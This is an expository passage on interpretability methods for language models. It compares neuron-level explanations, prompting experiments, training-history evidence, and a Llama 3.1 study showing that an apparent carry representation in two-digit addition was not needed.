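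Two recent works gave new reasons to explain models in terms of individual neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons are understandable one at a time, and estimated that about 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function. This estimate counts positive and negative activations separately, so a neuron that responds to one thing with positive values and to another with negative values doesn't count as mixed. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

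These findings count against the view that most neurons have a mix of unrelated roles, but they are compatible with concepts being spread over many neurons. Every neuron could have one clear role even if the model needed fifty of them to represent Paris. A neuron that rarely contributes two concepts at once might still contribute different concepts in different texts. A neuron with one main role could also have smaller ones, and their effects could add up across thousands of neurons.

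The best units for describing a model may differ across the network. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicts in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that no single tool will be best for every part. Balsam thinks the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between the attention steps, are already fairly easy to analyse. The attention heads and the lists of numbers passed from layer to layer may need other methods. This makes sense because a feed-forward layer applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, which gives single neurons a special role. The lists between layers have no such step, so there is less reason to expect each number in them to represent one thing.

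Researchers could directly compare a neuron-based explanation with a direction-based one by giving both the same number of parts and checking which better predicts the effect of swaps on new kinds of prompt. Choosing to explain networks only in terms of neurons wouldn't make explanations unique, because Méloux and colleagues did this for their XOR network and still found thousands of explanations.

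### Prompts as experiments

Researchers can also test an explanation without examining the network's internals. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, argue that varying prompts carefully is a form of behavioural science. They distinguish this from prompt engineering, the search for the wording that scores best on a task. When researchers use prompts scientifically, they test a claim that could turn out false, such as that adding "let's think step by step" improves accuracy on mathematics tests.

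Holtzman and Tan suggest that if we met an intelligent alien species, we would learn things by playing cards with its members that we couldn't learn by dissecting them. Language models are in some ways easier to study than people, because an experimenter can give the same model many versions of a question and it won't remember the earlier ones. Holtzman and Tan also argue that prompting has led to most of the important discoveries, including in-context learning and chain-of-thought reasoning, while work on models' internals has mostly confirmed what researchers already suspected.

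Prompting is better suited to discovering what models do than to explaining how they do it, but it can still eliminate some explanations. Holtzman and Tan mention a finding by McCoy's team that a model could decode a cipher but had trouble encoding a message with it. Both tasks use the same rule in opposite directions, so the result is evidence against the model having a general procedure for shifting letters.

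A similar test works for addition. The sums 47 + 38 and 44 + 41 both equal 85, but only the first requires a carry. Because the answer is the same, a difference in accuracy can't come from one answer being more common in text. If a model made more mistakes on the sum with a carry across many such pairs, that would suggest it adds in columns. Sums with a carry might still be harder for another reason, and an internal test would help check this. Internal tests also depend on good prompts, since swapping activations between two inputs is easiest to interpret when the inputs differ in only one relevant way.

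### How a model came to work that way

Another approach is to ask how a model acquired a behaviour. Biderman and colleagues argued in a 2026 position paper that researchers should treat a finished model as a snapshot of a training process. An account of training can apply to every model produced by the same kind of training, whereas an explanation of one set of weights applies only to those weights. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott makes a similar case in *How a model got its weights*.

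Trott gives an example from a 2024 study by Tyler Chang and colleagues, who compared small transformers with much simpler programs that predict a word by counting. The simplest program uses only how common each word is. The others count which words follow the previous one, two, three or four. During training, the transformers' predictions came to resemble each of these programs in turn, from the simplest to the most complex. Researchers have since found the same order in models of other sizes trained on other text, so it probably reflects how transformers in general learn from language.

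A model's training history can also help identify which of its parts matter. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how Pythia models distinguish the senses of a word such as "lamb", which is meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They compared the models' internal representations with people's ratings of how closely related the two uses are. The smallest model, with 14 million parameters, learned nearly everything it ever would about these distinctions in the first 1.4 percent of its training. At about the same time, two attention heads began to attend from "lamb" to the adjective. Disabling these heads worsened the match between the model's representations and people's ratings more than disabling other heads in the same layer did.

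Further tests counted against calling both heads disambiguation heads. When the researchers changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", one head attended mostly to "of". It had been attending to the previous word, which in the original sentences was always the adjective. The other head still attended to "friendly", but did much worse when a verb or noun gave the clue instead. In a model with 410 million parameters, some heads attended to the informative word through all these changes.

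The timing and the effect of disabling the heads were both real, but neither was enough to show what the heads did. A model's training history is more useful for ruling out explanations. A component that changes only after an ability has appeared can't explain how the model first acquired it, though it may matter later. In the smallest model, disabling one of the two heads did more harm early in training and disabling the other did more harm later, so the parts behind an ability can change while the ability remains. Training history could also narrow down the competing explanations that Méloux's team found, if some of the circuits formed only after the network had learned the task. This history is of little use to outsiders studying the largest commercial models, because the companies rarely release copies saved during training.

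### A carry that the model didn't need

The different kinds of evidence are most useful when a finding at one of Marr's levels rules out an explanation at another. Such a finding ruled out the explanation that Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, adds two-digit numbers column by column, storing whether to carry a 1.

The sum 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so copying the model's "no carry" record from the second into the first should lower the answer from 91 to 81. In the study of parasite features, Sutter and colleagues found a linear translation that made such swaps work well on sums they hadn't used to train it, and that result alone would suggest they had found the model's record of the carry.

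They then removed the two dimensions in which the translation had located the carry. If Llama had used those dimensions to carry, it should have got many sums wrong, because 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits need a carry. Accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1 percent.

This happened because the translation had combined two things that the model represented separately, as with the rule about women and plural verbs. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and another, at right angles to it, moved the answer up or down by ten. The researchers could even train translations that used the presence of a carry to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no sensible method of addition would do.

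The removal experiment's result is about the implementation, but it is also strong evidence against the claim that Llama's addition algorithm consults this particular record of the carry. The evidence isn't quite conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate when they lose a part. If Llama doesn't use this record, it may keep a real carry somewhere else or add by a method that doesn't need one.
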